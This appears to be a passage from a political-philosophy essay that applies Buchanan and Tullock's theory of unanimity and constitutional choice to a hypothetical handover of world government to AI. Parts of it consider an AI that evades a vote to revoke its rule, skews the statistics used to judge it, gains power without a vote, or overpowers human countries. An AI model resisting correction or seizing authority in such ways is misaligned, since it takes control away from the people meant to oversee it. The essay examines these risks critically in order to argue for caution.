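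In a vote to take power back, voters would have to judge whether they would be better off without the AI, but the AI would have changed the world so much that they could hardly tell what would have happened otherwise. The AI could also influence the statistics they used to judge it. A vote to remove it would take effect only if the AI accepted the result or could not evade it.

Rost sees a few ways a handover could remain revocable. The AI might value being correctable, which requires its designers to have given it the right aims. It might be built so that it could not evade correction however clever it became, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for systems this capable. Or it might decide for itself that keeping people's trust is the best way to govern. Rost leaves that last possibility open, and he classes the problem of correcting the AI as one that technical progress might solve.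 He also suggests that several AIs could check one another. His argument therefore does not rule out a revocable handover, but it is a reason to ask for proof that revocation would work before relying on it.

One could object that Rost has fixed the result in advance. He takes his tests from democratic and republican theory, which expects citizens to understand and challenge their rulers, and applies them to a ruler whom citizens cannot understand. He replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for instance, while a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. He adds that each failure might reveal a limitation of the theory rather than a fault in AI rule, and he states which values the tests assume.

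The reply only partly succeeds. Human institutions get varied results on the tests, which shows that the tests can distinguish between them, but not that a vastly superior ruler could ever pass. Rost also calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to undermine oversight, so it is almost true by definition that oversight weakens across such a gap. Only evidence about a particular AI and its overseers could show whether the gap between that AI and people would be radical in this sense.

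The less reliable the right to end a handover is, the larger the vote the handover should need. Suppose an unwanted permanent handover is 20 times as bad as being denied a wanted one, but an unwanted handover that people can end after ten years is only twice as bad. If the right to end it is certain to work, the weight w is 2 and the required share is about 67%. If the right has a 90% chance of working, w is 3.8 and the required share is about 79%, so an 80% vote just passes. If the chance is 50%, w is 11 and the required share is about 92%, so an 80% vote fails.

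## Could everyone agree to a handover?

If every adult in the world voted for a handover, nobody would need to work out whether 80% or 92% was enough. Unanimity may be less hopeless than it sounds, even on so divisive a question. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people can agree on rules more easily than on policies, because those choosing a lasting rule often don't know whom it will favour.

### How not knowing helps people agree

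The veil of uncertainty is people's real ignorance of how a lasting, general rule will affect them. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock described a person who can't predict whether he will be on the winning or losing side of any particular issue. He assumes he will sometimes win and sometimes lose. He is still selfish, but because he can't tell which rule would help his own group, he looks for rules that would suit anybody.

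The economist Bryan Caplan writes for Econlib that Buchanan's standard example was accident law. You may know a lot about yourself without knowing whether you will one day injure someone or be injured. Almost everyone is in the same position, so people might agree almost unanimously on who should pay.

Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, traced this uncertainty to the generality and permanence of rules. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price for milk because he can see what it would cost him. He might still accept a general rule against political interference with prices, because he would lose his subsidy but pay less for other things, and he can't easily tell how the two would balance. As for permanence, a requirement to balance the budget means little if it lasts one year, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to foresee who will gain from it.

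Suppose, for illustration, that AI rule would make 80% of people better off by 10 each and 20% worse off by 30 each. If everyone knows which group they belong to, the vote splits 80 to 20. If nobody knows, each person has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 30. That is an average gain of 2, so everyone who goes by averages votes yes. If the losers would lose 50 each, the average becomes a loss of 2, and the same voters all vote no. Uncertainty behind the veil can therefore produce unanimity for or against a handover. The result flips when the loss is four times the gain, the same ratio at which an 80% vote was just enough in the weighted version of Rae's model.

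Brennan and Buchanan thought that when the stakes were high, people facing real uncertainty would try first to avoid possible disasters rather than go by averages. In their example, a community considers picking one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Citizens would almost surely reject the plan, even though each has the same chance of being picked, because the harm an arbitrary jailer could do to them far outweighs the benefit of perhaps being the jailer.

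A supporter of handover can fairly reply that people would choose the AIs after years of testing, not by lot. But this reply relies on people knowing a good deal about how the AIs would rule. The less they know, the more the handover resembles the random jailer, and the more likely cautious people are to vote no. People's uncertainty about their own place makes agreement easier only if they are fairly confident about how the rule will work.

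### Real ignorance and imagined ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked readers to imagine people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents, religion or values. This hypothetical position is a way of working out what would be fair.

Brennan and Buchanan doubted that real people could choose as though they had forgotten who they were, and their own account doesn't require this. Caplan illustrates the difference from Rawls with a reigning king. Rawls's method would require him to ignore that he is king. Under Buchanan's method he remains king throughout, and the others have to find rules that even he can expect to benefit from. The two methods give the same result only in the extreme case where people really know nothing about their future positions.

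This difference matters for a woman whose religion forbids her to accept a machine as ruler. A follower of Rawls could ask her what she would choose if she didn't know that she held this faith. Buchanan requires her to consent knowing that she holds it, which makes his test harder to pass but means that any agreement she gives is really hers.

Since Buchanan's uncertainty is real, the people who draft a proposal can increase it, for example by delaying the start. Vermeule (2001), a legal scholar, observed that if a decision's effects last long enough, people can't predict what their descendants will be like, and so can't tell which choice would favour them. People voting now on a handover that would begin in 200 years could not know whether their descendants would be officials, shareholders or neither. Such a proposal might win more votes than an immediate handover. But its supporters would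 not live to see the cures or wealth they had hoped for, and nobody who had voted would live under the result.

### Who could already see where they would stand

The standard case has some features that make agreement easier. The AIs would decide very many questions over centuries, and no voter could predict how all of them would turn out. The breadth of the proposal could also help, as it did with the dairy farmer. A judge might oppose handing only the courts to AIs but accept handing them everything, if she expected better medicine and safer streets to make up for losing her post.

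However, people would know from the first day of a handover that every human being will be among the governed, with no final say. They would still be uncertain how well they would live under AI rule. Someone who cares mostly about self-government therefore faces no veil, even though the veil is thick for someone who cares mostly about income.

Some people could also predict much about their material position after a handover. Presidents, generals and senior judges would lose their power. The owners of AI companies might expect their shares to rise sharply, although they would keep their property only as long as the AIs allowed it. A woman of 85 might live under AI rule for only five years, so its permanence adds little to her uncertainty, while a man of 20 would be committing most of his life to it.

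Buchanan and Tullock listed six conditions that must all hold before a self-interested person would support a rule designed to favour his own group. For example, he must be able to predict which issues will come up, and he must expect to gain more on some of them than he loses on the rest. They conceded that the first four conditions might often hold, but relied on the last two failing. Those require him to know almost everything about the issues ahead and to get everyone else to agree to his rule.

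By their argument, a general could not get a constitution written to benefit generals, because the other citizens would refuse it. But the argument gives him no reason to vote for a handover. He already has his command and can keep it by voting no, without anyone else's agreement.

Critics think that this happens often in real constitution-making. In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan argued that most constitutional rules are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". He drew his evidence from the United States Constitution and proposed reading Magna Carta to test his view against Buchanan's. The post is a blog challenge, not a systematic study, but King makes a related concession in *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a sympathetic review of Brennan and Buchanan's book. He concedes that people changing existing rules can predict how the change will affect them, so those who expect to lose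 will have to be bought off.

Alves goes further in *No salvation through constitutions*, arguing that the whole approach depends on people being uncertain of their own future identity. He thinks Buchanan and Tullock passed over a serious problem when they called such uncertainty likely at any constitutional stage. Alves overstates his case when he says these people in practice have no "self", since Buchanan and Tullock's voter knows who he is and is unsure only of his later role. But in a vote on a handover, many people would know their later role too.

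Buchanan and Tullock say their theory fails where people can predict that one coalition will always dominate, and this limit could also apply to the humans voting on a handover. The theory requires people to come to the discussion as equals, meaning that they accept their differences "without rancor" and that none of those differences clearly marks out a lasting bloc. Religious believers would be such a bloc if they could see that AI rule would always go against them.

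Movement between groups would make this limit less serious. Buchanan and Tullock valued such movement because someone in the weaker group today might be in the stronger one later. Some people do move between the groups that a handover would divide, as when officials retire, shareholders sell, or believers sometimes lose their faith. But after a handover, a person could change groups many times and never gain any authority.

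### Interests, predictions and convictions

People's uncertainty about their own positions can resolve only the disagreements that come from those positions. In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) divided a person's preference for a rule into an interest part, which concerns the results the person wants, and a theory part, which concerns what the person expects the rule to do. In their account of political agreement, a social contract mainly reconciles people's interests, while dialogue mainly helps them improve their theories.

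Three people might oppose a handover for different reasons. A government minister objects out of self-interest because she would lose her job, and compensation might win her over. An engineer expects the AIs to behave well only until they are in charge. His objection rests on a theory, and good evidence about the AIs could change his mind. A teacher expects to lose no income or position and accepts every hopeful prediction about AI rule, but he still votes no because he thinks people ought to govern themselves even if they do it badly.

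Disagreement about the worth of AI successors is often like the teacher's. The more radical successionists would welcome a future full of flourishing AIs and no people, while others would regard it as a catastrophe. Neither side would be alive to gain or lose from it. Some of their disagreement may be factual, such as whether AIs can be conscious, and evidence might narrow it. But even if they agreed that the AIs would be conscious and happy, they could still disagree about whether that, or anything else, could make up for the end of humanity.

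Treating such convictions as interests doesn't put them behind a veil of uncertainty. Brennan and Buchanan let people pursue anything they like, including the good of others, as long as each person judges what is good for himself or herself. But their claim that more general and permanent rules make people less certain of the effects "regardless of what the participant seeks to maximize" is too broad. If the teacher wants human beings to keep final authority, a permanent handover is certain to defeat his aim, and its permanence can't make him less sure of that.

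Bentham's Bulldog would be more likely to treat the disagreement as one about moral truth, which intelligent AIs might help to settle. It would then be closer to a conflict of theories, which the two sides could argue out as scientists do. Brennan and Buchanan rejected this comparison. They thought scientists can work together because they all accept truth as a goal outside themselves, whereas politics has no public good apart from what individuals value. According to King, Buchanan held this view more firmly than Brennan did. King also sees a danger in the opposite view, because people who are sure they know the right rules may see little point in discussing them with anyone else. A supporter who is certain that AI successors matter more than people might likewise see little point in holding a vote.

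A conviction about who should rule, or about what AI lives are worth, isn't clearly an interest or a theory. People can revise such convictions, perhaps through argument or through living alongside AIs for a generation. But the veil of uncertainty would not change them, because people already know what they believe.

It is hard to say how many people share the teacher's conviction. Buchanan came to doubt that everyone wants freedom and the responsibility that goes with it. Pierre Lemieux recalls on Econlib that Buchanan noticed a growing number of people who seemed to want the state to treat them like children. If Buchanan was right, some voters might be glad to let AIs take over the burden of governing. That would bring the vote closer to unanimity, but people like the teacher could still veto the handover.

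### Choosing a rule and choosing its results

The economist Anthony de Jasay thought that Buchanan's distinction between choosing rules and choosing results was empty. Lemieux's summary in *Princess Mathilde and the Immorality of Politics* is that choosing a decision rule is logically equivalent to choosing its probable outcomes. If people can't agree unanimously on how to divide a cake, they can't agree unanimously on a rule that will probably divide it the same way, because one person who expects a smaller slice can block the agreement.

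Buchanan's side can accept the equivalence and still resist de Jasay's conclusion. A law on accidents does amount to a pattern of payments between drivers and pedestrians, but everyone can prefer the same pattern if nobody knows which of the two they will be. De Jasay's conclusion follows only if people can also predict their own place in the pattern, and for many ordinary rules they can't predict it well. Lemieux considers the debate unsettled, and the answer probably varies by rule.

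de Jasay, in *Coronation, Social Contract and All That*, also attacked from the other direction. A person who accepts a social contract, he wrote, agrees to buy "a pig in a poke", and possibly a long series of them, at a price that others will set later. Some people might take the offer and others would not. He thought it "extravagant and presumptuous" to insist that nobody could reasonably refuse.

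His two arguments are hard to reconcile, because in the first people can foresee the results of a rule and in the second they can't. But either kind of voter could prevent unanimity. Those who can see that they will lose have a reason to vote no, and some of those who can't foresee the results will vote no out of caution, as Brennan and Buchanan expected people to do with the random jailer. A handover would give both kinds a reason to refuse, because it is certain that the AIs would rule and nobody knows exactly what they would do.

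### How far Americans are from agreeing

Most polls about AI ask how fast it is advancing or what effects people expect, not who should have final authority. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed in February thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were unsure. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned and 10% were more excited, but the 2026 poll's margin of error was 1.8 percentage points, so these small changes may only reflect sampling error.

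In a survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade, and 17% expected a positive one.

We can't infer from these answers how people would vote on a handover. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might still want to hand over power once the systems are safe, while someone excited about AI in daily life might be horrified by the idea of obeying it. But the polls do show that few people start out enthusiastic, which makes near-unanimous support for a much bigger step hard to imagine at present.

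Opinion on AI's pace, at least, does not divide Americans into two party blocs, the kind of division that Buchanan and Tullock worried about. A YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, conducted around the end of May, found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Differences by age are less clear. In the same poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI was about right, against 18% of older people. But in a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly half of adults under 30 believed that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. Younger people may be somewhat more comfortable with the speed of AI but more worried about its effects. The surveys used different questions and age groups, so they are a poor basis for predicting that young and old would vote differently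 on a handover.

In the survey closest to the standard case, by Blue Rose Research and reported by Teslo, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Unlike Wicksell's procedure, the survey did not offer respondents compensation or let them negotiate the terms, so some of the opponents might be open to a bargain. But even if bargaining and good evidence reduced the opposition to 1%, more than two million American adults would still be against a handover, and under unanimity each of them could stop it for the whole world.

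### Agreement given and agreement inferred

A supporter could argue that, even without an actual unanimous vote, everyone has consented in some other sense. Buchanan and Tullock's theory allows this argument. According to an Econlib review of their book, it doesn't matter that nobody ever signed their social contract, because the contract is only a conceptual way of expressing the idea that all members of a society need to agree on its fundamental rules.

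Brennan and Buchanan went further. In *Constitutional Democracy*, Lemieux quotes their view that anyone who takes part in a game is bound by its rules as if they had promised to follow them, and that the same is true of members of a society even if they have "no effective option to not playing". He finds this a strong claim and worries that authoritarian governments could use it to tell their victims that they had consented to their own oppression.

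The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard had made a harsher version of this complaint. In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, he wrote that Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule served mainly to "put a stamp of approval on existing government actions". That is unfair to *The Calculus of Consent* as a whole, since Buchanan and Tullock criticised much of what majorities do. But it is a reasonable warning about inferring consent from obedience.

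After a handover, almost everyone would presumably obey the AIs, use their services and accept their decisions in disputes. If obeying without an alternative counts as consent, then all these people would have consented, including those who voted no. The same would be true if the AIs had seized power without a vote, so this standard of consent is no use for deciding whether to hand over power.

The economist Viktor Vanberg offered a more modest account of consent in a discussion of Buchanan's work published by Liberty Fund (2013). He argued that even fairly small associations have to allow rule changes without unanimity, and that countries have still more reason to. In his view, citizens therefore cannot veto particular constitutional changes except by leaving, and the value of that right depends on whether they have somewhere else to go.

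Vanberg's account would help supporters if one country handed itself over to AI and its objectors could move to a neighbouring one. Those who stayed would have meaningfully consented, though less so if they were too poor to move or no other country would take them. American loyalists left in a similar way after the War of Independence. Lemieux notes that no unanimous contract founded the United States, and that loyalists who refused to accept the new country had to flee. In the standard case there would be no other country to flee to, so the option to leave, which is Vanberg's substitute for a veto, would be worthless.

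It is also hard to infer consent from what people would choose if they were rational and fully informed, even if an AI could predict people's choices very well. The prediction would have to specify how people's views would change as they learned more, and supporters and opponents would disagree about that just as they disagree about the handover. Buchanan also located value in what individuals themselves want. On his view, if a person says no, neither a forecast that she would say yes nor the choice of a hypothetical, infinitely better-informed version of her can override her refusal.

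### Whether a unanimous yes would be enough

If every living adult voted for a handover, Buchanan's principles would seem to justify it, since he judged rules only by whether people agreed to them. The vote would leave out people not yet born, but no vote could include them.

How people came to agree still matters. In *On Treating Like Cases Alike*, a review of a later book by Buchanan and Roger Congleton, de Jasay points out that people compare a social contract with what they would have without it. If the alternative is life without any collective action, which he thinks would be utter misery, they will accept almost any terms. Similarly, everyone might vote for AI rule in the middle of a nuclear crisis, but their consent would show only that AI rule looked better than the crisis, not that it was a good way to govern the world.

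Everyone could also be wrong about the same thing. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, a unanimous vote shows that nobody thinks the handover conflicts with their interests, but not that the theory behind the votes is true. People might all vote for a handover because the AIs appeared benevolent when they weren't. The danger is greater if most people formed their opinion of AI rule with the help of AIs.

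Brennan and Buchanan had both a moral and a practical reason for wanting unanimity. According to Lemieux, they thought that people who had not agreed to a rule could not be counted on to follow it, and that a rule is useless unless people expect one another to follow it. This gives human governments some reason to seek broad consent even if they care nothing for their citizens. AIs with final authority over force might be able to make everyone comply, so they would have much less need for agreement. The moral reason, that all people are equals and nobody is entitled to rule another without consent, would remain, but it would protect people only if the AIs accepted it.

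De Jasay thought every social contract suffers from a similar weakness. Defenders of the social contract say people need a state to enforce their agreements, but then nobody can enforce the social contract against the state. He was more interested in the medieval idea of a contract of government between society and its ruler. Nobles and towns kept enough armed force to hold the king to his side of the bargain. In the standard case, people would give up control of force along with everything else, so they would have no means left to hold the AIs to the terms everyone had accepted.

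## What a veto protects when no agreement is reached

Under a unanimity rule, one vote against a handover defeats it, and the world goes on as before. In the standard case, that means humans continue to rule. The veto protects whatever was already happening when people failed to agree, whether or not that was human rule. At present, it protects both humans' final authority and private firms' development of ever more capable AI.

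### One dissenter against everyone else

Suppose 99 people out of 100 want humans to govern and one wants AIs to. If humans govern now, a unanimity rule keeps them in charge, as nearly everyone wants. If AIs govern now and would obey a vote, the same rule keeps the AIs in charge, because one person can block the return to human rule. Majority rule would choose humans in both cases.

Theorists call a voting rule neutral if it treats the options alike, so that reversing everyone's preferences reverses the result. Simple majority rule is neutral in this sense, unlike unanimity. In *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, Munger and Vanberg (2021) distinguish two complaints about unanimity's lack of neutrality. One is that the status quo needs fewer votes to survive than any alternative needs to replace it. The other is that people who happen to like the status quo get more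 power than people who don't. In *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, Viktor Vanberg (2004) says that one of the most common objections to Buchanan's whole approach is that it favours the status quo.

Buchanan and Tullock had presented unanimity as the one rule under which nobody can impose a burden on anybody else. The British philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that a lone dissenter imposes the status quo on everyone else, and Rae developed the objection ten years later in his essay on consensual decision. A government that does nothing has still chosen a policy, and some people may suffer badly from it. In Rae's example, a rule of consent entitles him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even if giving it up would feed your sick child.

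In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock imagined a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. If clean air is worth more to the residents than a filter costs the factory, the residents can pay for the filter, and everyone will agree to install it. If no such payment could win everyone's agreement, even with free bargaining, Buchanan and Tullock called the harm "only apparent and not real". On this view, a veto blocks only changes that were not worth making. But this measures a harm by what its victims can pay to stop it. The parents of a sick child may need a coat far more than its owner does and have nothing to offer for it.

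A veto is also cheap to buy. Rae quotes Alexander Hamilton's argument against a two-thirds requirement. In Hamilton's example, a country needs to make peace but its ally wants the war to continue. With a two-thirds requirement, the ally could keep the war going by bribing fewer legislators than under majority rule. Under unanimity, one bribe would be enough. Anyone who profits from the present state of AI could likewise protect it by winning over a single voter.

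Supporters of unanimity can disagree about what should happen when a vote fails. The usual assumption is that existing policy continues. Wicksell, as Rae reads him, required unanimous consent to sustain spending as well as to increase it, so a failed vote could end an existing programme. Rae thinks John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who fought federal tariffs, also wanted dissenters to have a remedy against existing laws. Suppose a law licenses firms to build advanced AI. Under the usual assumption, one firm could keep the licences in force by vetoing any change to the law. If the licences lapsed unless everyone agreed to renew them, one opponent could end them.

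### Buchanan's replies

Buchanan answered the objection in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the fifth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He argued that the status quo is special simply because it exists, and that any proposal has to begin with the rules people now have ("We start from here"). He denied that this was a defence of those rules, and thought almost everyone would prefer to change some of them. Nearly thirty years later, in *The Status of the Status Quo* (2004), he returned to how a status quo emerges and what value it has.

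The economist Peter Boettke, writing for Liberty Fund, says a reformer should treat her proposal as a hypothesis that a change would benefit everyone, and test it by seeking agreement. If the change would hurt people the status quo favours, she must be ready to compensate them. Munger and Vanberg add that Buchanan wanted her to actually pay, because only the person who bears a loss can tell whether the payment makes up for it.

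The fact that all change starts from the present does not give anyone a veto, because a parliament that decides by majority also starts from the present. Buchanan's better reply was to ask who would impose a change that some people reject, and what would give them the right. A majority can't simply authorize itself. Munger and Vanberg use this to argue that critics who call the status quo illegitimate need a way to measure legitimacy other than agreement. Buchanan doubted that there was one. In an exchange with the economist Warren Samuels in 1975, he asked, "who are you and I to impose our private values" on social change?

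The challenge is fair, but it also applies to the dissenter. When one person blocks a change that everyone else wants, that person's private values settle the matter for all of them. Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan that avoids some of this difficulty, in which unanimous agreement is perhaps sufficient to make a change legitimate but not necessary. A handover without everyone's consent would then lack Buchanan's justification, though it might have another.

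In a foreword to *The Calculus of Consent*, Robert Tollison called it shortsighted to think that the book's emphasis on unanimity would preserve the status quo. He pointed to the many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority voting that the book had inspired. These studies show how much the book influenced scholars, but they don't show whether requiring unanimity would block change.

Buchanan also argued that people who do well out of the status quo will sometimes agree to change it. In his example in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, two people, A and B, live without any law. Each spends effort on stealing and on guarding against theft, and they end up with 10 and 2. They agree to disarm, which is worth 5 to each, so A has 15 and B has 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a return to fighting would leave them with 6 each. B now has much less reason to respect A's 15, so A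 may accept a new division of 13 and 9.

A can accept this out of self-interest, because giving up 2 now is a smaller loss than he would face otherwise. If they started again from 6 each and disarmed on the same terms, both would have 11, so A would lose 4. If order broke down completely, A would lose 9. In a large society, A's main worry is that the state will become unwilling to enforce his claims. Buchanan used the term "renegotiation expectations" for what people think they would get from a new agreement, and he expected order to weaken as existing rights moved further from those expectations. He conceded that the people on top might refuse to give anything up, especially if they controlled the government, and that revolution might follow.

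This reply shows how an unequal status quo can change by agreement, but A gives way because B has become stronger, not because B is in need. The sick child's parents would get the coat only if they could make trouble for its owner. In *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan also traced people's original holdings to their relative strength, because people could bargain only once they knew what they would have without an agreement.

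Buchanan considered only people, but his example could apply to a handover with humanity in A's place and AIs in B's. If people came to expect that AIs would soon be able to seize power, they might all agree to cede some authority early, on better terms than they could get later. But A can go back to fighting if B breaks the new agreement, which people could not do after a handover.

Similar fears could lead an AI firm to compromise. A founder who expected the public to demand that the government seize his company after a serious accident might accept limits on what it could build. He would not have that reason to accept them if he expected to become too powerful for any government to control.

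### Human rule or the freedom to build

The handover could come to a vote, and so could the opposite proposal, a prohibition on building ever more capable AI. Firms don't vote, but under unanimity a single owner's vote would be enough to protect a firm.

| What continues without agreement | Proposal | Who can veto it under unanimity | What majority rule would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings keep final authority | AIs take final authority permanently | Anyone who prefers human rule | Approve the handover if more than half want it |
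| Firms remain free to build ever more capable AI | A prohibition on building it | Anyone who wants the building to continue, including one firm's owner | Approve the prohibition if more than half want it |

With 80% in favour, a proposal to hand over the world to AI and a proposal to stop a firm would both pass under majority rule and fail under unanimity. Someone who says 80% is too few for the handover therefore has to explain why it should be enough to stop the firm.

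Both rows describe the same world, so the two vetoes can work against each other. Suppose nobody has agreed to a handover, and one founder has blocked the prohibition. His firm then builds an AI that gradually takes control of governments. Billions of people could have vetoed a handover, but none was ever put to a vote. A veto over handing power to AI protects human rule only if something also stops AI from taking power without a vote.

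Who has to pay, and who can refuse, depends on whether the firm starts out free to build. If it does, people could pay it to stop, as Buchanan and Tullock's factory example suggests. If its owners valued that freedom at 80 billion dollars, eight billion people could buy them out for 10 dollars each. But other firms could then threaten to build the same thing to get paid too, and a founder who thought AI successors mattered more than people might refuse any price. If the firm instead needed everyone's permission to build, it would have to satisfy eight billion people, any of whom could refuse.

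A handover replaces the people who make the rules, while a prohibition limits what firms may do and leaves the same people in charge. That difference could justify treating the two proposals differently. The prohibition is a policy by the test of who decides, so a country that already accepts majority rule for policies could pass it against the firm's wishes. The owner's best answer would be that Buchanan and Tullock wanted nearly everyone to agree before a community restricted established property rights. That answer depends on whether the freedom to build an AI that could rule the world is an established right.

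### What could settle the starting point

Existing law is the obvious place to look for what a veto protects, and it comes closest to Buchanan's own approach. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he described a right as a shared expectation. A landowner expects other people to keep off the land in certain ways, and they must share that expectation. People plainly expect firms to be free to write and sell software, but it is much less clear that they expect a firm to be free to build something that could displace every government on earth.

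Buchanan thought that when expectations conflict, the state has to decide what the existing rights are, and he distinguished this from changing undisputed rights. A court could therefore find that the freedom to write software never included building a possible ruler, in which case a prohibition would not take away an established right. The firm would argue that the law allows whatever it does not forbid. Anyone who settles the starting point by law has to assume that existing law covers the case or that some court has the authority to extend it. They also have to assume that existing rights deserve protection, which Wicksell accepted only where the distribution of property was already just.

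Buchanan valued the status quo partly because it lets people predict what others will do and plan. That is a better argument for protecting human authority than for protecting the freedom to build AI, since what a firm builds next year may upset everybody's plans even if no law changes.

The earlier theory helps less with this question. Block and DiLorenzo (2001), in *Constitutional Economics and the Calculus of Consent*, criticize Buchanan and Tullock for choosing to "jump over" the initial definition of human and property rights. They ask how people can consent to a contract before it is clear that they have any rights. They begin instead with libertarian rights that exist before any agreement. But libertarians would still have to decide whether building a dangerous AI violates those rights or exercises them.

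The starting point could instead be that everyone has a right not to be subjected to a new ruler. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff distinguished authority, the right to command and be obeyed, from power, the ability to force people to comply. A thief with a gun has power over his victim but no authority, and the same would be true of an AI that took control without consent. If people have this right, each can refuse a handover whatever the law says, and each has a complaint against a firm whose AI is likely to end up ruling them.

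This answer assumes a moral right that exists before any agreement, which Buchanan tried to do without. Anyone who uses the right against a firm must also predict that its AI would come to rule, and the firm will dispute that. A right against new rulers alone would again favour the status quo, because it would protect existing governments, including dictatorships, that billions of people never chose. Extending the right to every ruler one has not accepted would condemn most human governments along with the AIs, which is close to the anarchist conclusion that Wolff defended.

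Another approach could start from Buchanan and Tullock's view that private acts and collective decisions both impose external costs. A firm can expose everyone to the risk of being ruled by AI, while a prohibition can deny patients a cure and owners their profits. This approach assumes that people can estimate such costs and that an unwanted risk counts as an external cost in the same way as unwanted smoke.

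If that is right, the firm can't claim that its freedom leaves everyone else alone. But the external costs don't determine who should start with the veto. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, the residents compensate the factory for cleaning up, which gives the factory the right to emit smoke. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they also assumed that existing property rights put some limit on the harm private people can do to one another. That assumption is reasonable for factory smoke but much riskier for an AI that could overpower the courts and police who enforce those limits.

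### Permission from everyone or only from the willing

Liberty Matters' *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* distinguishes two kinds of unanimity. Under individual unanimity, any group of people who agree on something may do it. Under collective unanimity, the whole political body must authorize the act, so any member can block it. If three of five neighbours want to buy a boat together, individual unanimity allows it, but under collective unanimity either of the other two can stop them, even though those two would pay nothing.

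The essay is almost certainly by the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt. His signed lead essay in the same exchange, *Anthony de Jasay and the Political Economy of the State* (2015), makes the same argument about vetoes, and he has elsewhere called Buchanan a "communitarian" philosopher because of Buchanan's use of unanimity.

Kliemt argues that a veto in any area presupposes that nobody may act there without everyone's permission. If the three neighbours were free to buy the boat, the other two could complain but would have nothing to veto. He concludes that Buchanan and Tullock implicitly placed whole areas of life under collective control to protect individuals within them. In the AI case, firms would then need everyone's permission to build, so the veto would belong to opponents of building rather than to the firms.

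Buchanan and Tullock's examples don't fit this reading well. They asked when people should move an activity from private to collective control, which suggests that private choice comes first. They also had the residents pay the factory to reduce its smoke, which would have been unnecessary if the factory had needed their permission to emit it. On this evidence, prohibiting AI needs unanimous support but building it does not. Kliemt may still be right about the logic of vetoes in general, since someone can veto a prohibition only if the people who want it are not free to impose it. His argument implies that a veto over AI depends on an earlier judgement about who may act without permission.

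De Jasay took the opposite starting point. According to Kliemt, he held that before any conventions exist, people are free to act as they see fit, even in ways that harm others. A firm would then need nobody's permission to build an AI, or perhaps even to put it in power. Kliemt considers the objection that this would let people impose a state on others, and replies that the others would be just as free to resist and would have no duty to submit. That freedom may be worth something against a weak government, but it would be of little use against AIs that controlled all the weapons.

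### Ceding only one's own share

Individual unanimity suggests a compromise. Perhaps the 80% who want AI rule could hand over their own share of control and the 20% could keep theirs, so that neither group would need to outvote the other.

People could cede many private decisions to an AI. A woman could let one choose her job, invest her savings and plan her days, and a group of friends could let one run the farm they own together. Other people might find this foolish, but they would still make their own choices. If the woman could cancel the arrangement, she would be ceding much less than the standard case requires.

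Political control is harder to divide, because a vote helps to decide what happens to other people. Suppose 30 of 100 voters permanently let the same AI cast their votes. To win a majority of 51, the AI needs only 21 of the other 70 voters, or 30%. If 51 people cede their votes, it needs nobody else, and the other 49 must live under its decisions even though they ceded nothing. A disciplined party can have the same effect, but its supporters can leave it at the next election.

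People who live side by side can't each choose whether AIs or humans hold final authority over law and force. If a driver who has accepted AI rule injures a pedestrian who hasn't, either the AIs or a human court must make the final decision. If the AIs make it, the pedestrian is living under AI rule, and if the court makes it, the driver is still partly under human rule.

In the simplest economic model of a trade, two people exchange goods without affecting anyone else. Munger and Vanberg note that Buchanan could apply this model to politics without worrying about outsiders because he included the entire community in the agreement. If only the people who were willing handed control to AI, everyone else would be outside the agreement but still exposed to its effects. The handover would respect everyone's consent only if it affected nobody outside the agreement.

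Separate territories would come closest to meeting this condition. People willing to be governed by AIs could found their own country, and everyone else could stay under human governments. People who regretted their choice could leave if the AIs let them go and another country took them in. Children born under AI rule would not have chosen it, though children elsewhere do not choose their governments either.

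The greater difficulty is that the AI country might become much stronger than its neighbours. It could win their markets, outspend them on weapons, or make their governments depend on its technology. The human countries would still formally have final authority, but how much they kept in practice would depend on what they could get in a conflict. In Buchanan's example, someone who would get nothing from fighting could still get 5 from peace, because the stronger side also saves 5 by not fighting. AIs that could win with almost no effort or losses would save almost nothing by making peace, so they would need some other reason to leave the human countries alone.

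## Handover by lesser majorities or by small steps

A veto protects an objector only against proposals that need everyone's agreement, and AIs could come to rule without winning such a vote. People might unanimously agree to let a smaller majority decide the matter. Or they might pass a series of ordinary laws that add up to a handover, although nobody proposed one.

### Agreeing that three-quarters can decide

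Buchanan and Tullock expected people to give up unanimity for most decisions to reduce bargaining. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they wrote that constitutional decisions to depart from unanimity "may command unanimous consent", even though some later decisions would leave somebody worse off.

Suppose every adult agrees that three-quarters of voters can decide any worldwide question. Ten years later, 80% vote for the standard case. The other 20% agreed to the rule but not to the handover. The theory doesn't limit what a unanimously adopted rule may cover, so the handover seems legitimate.

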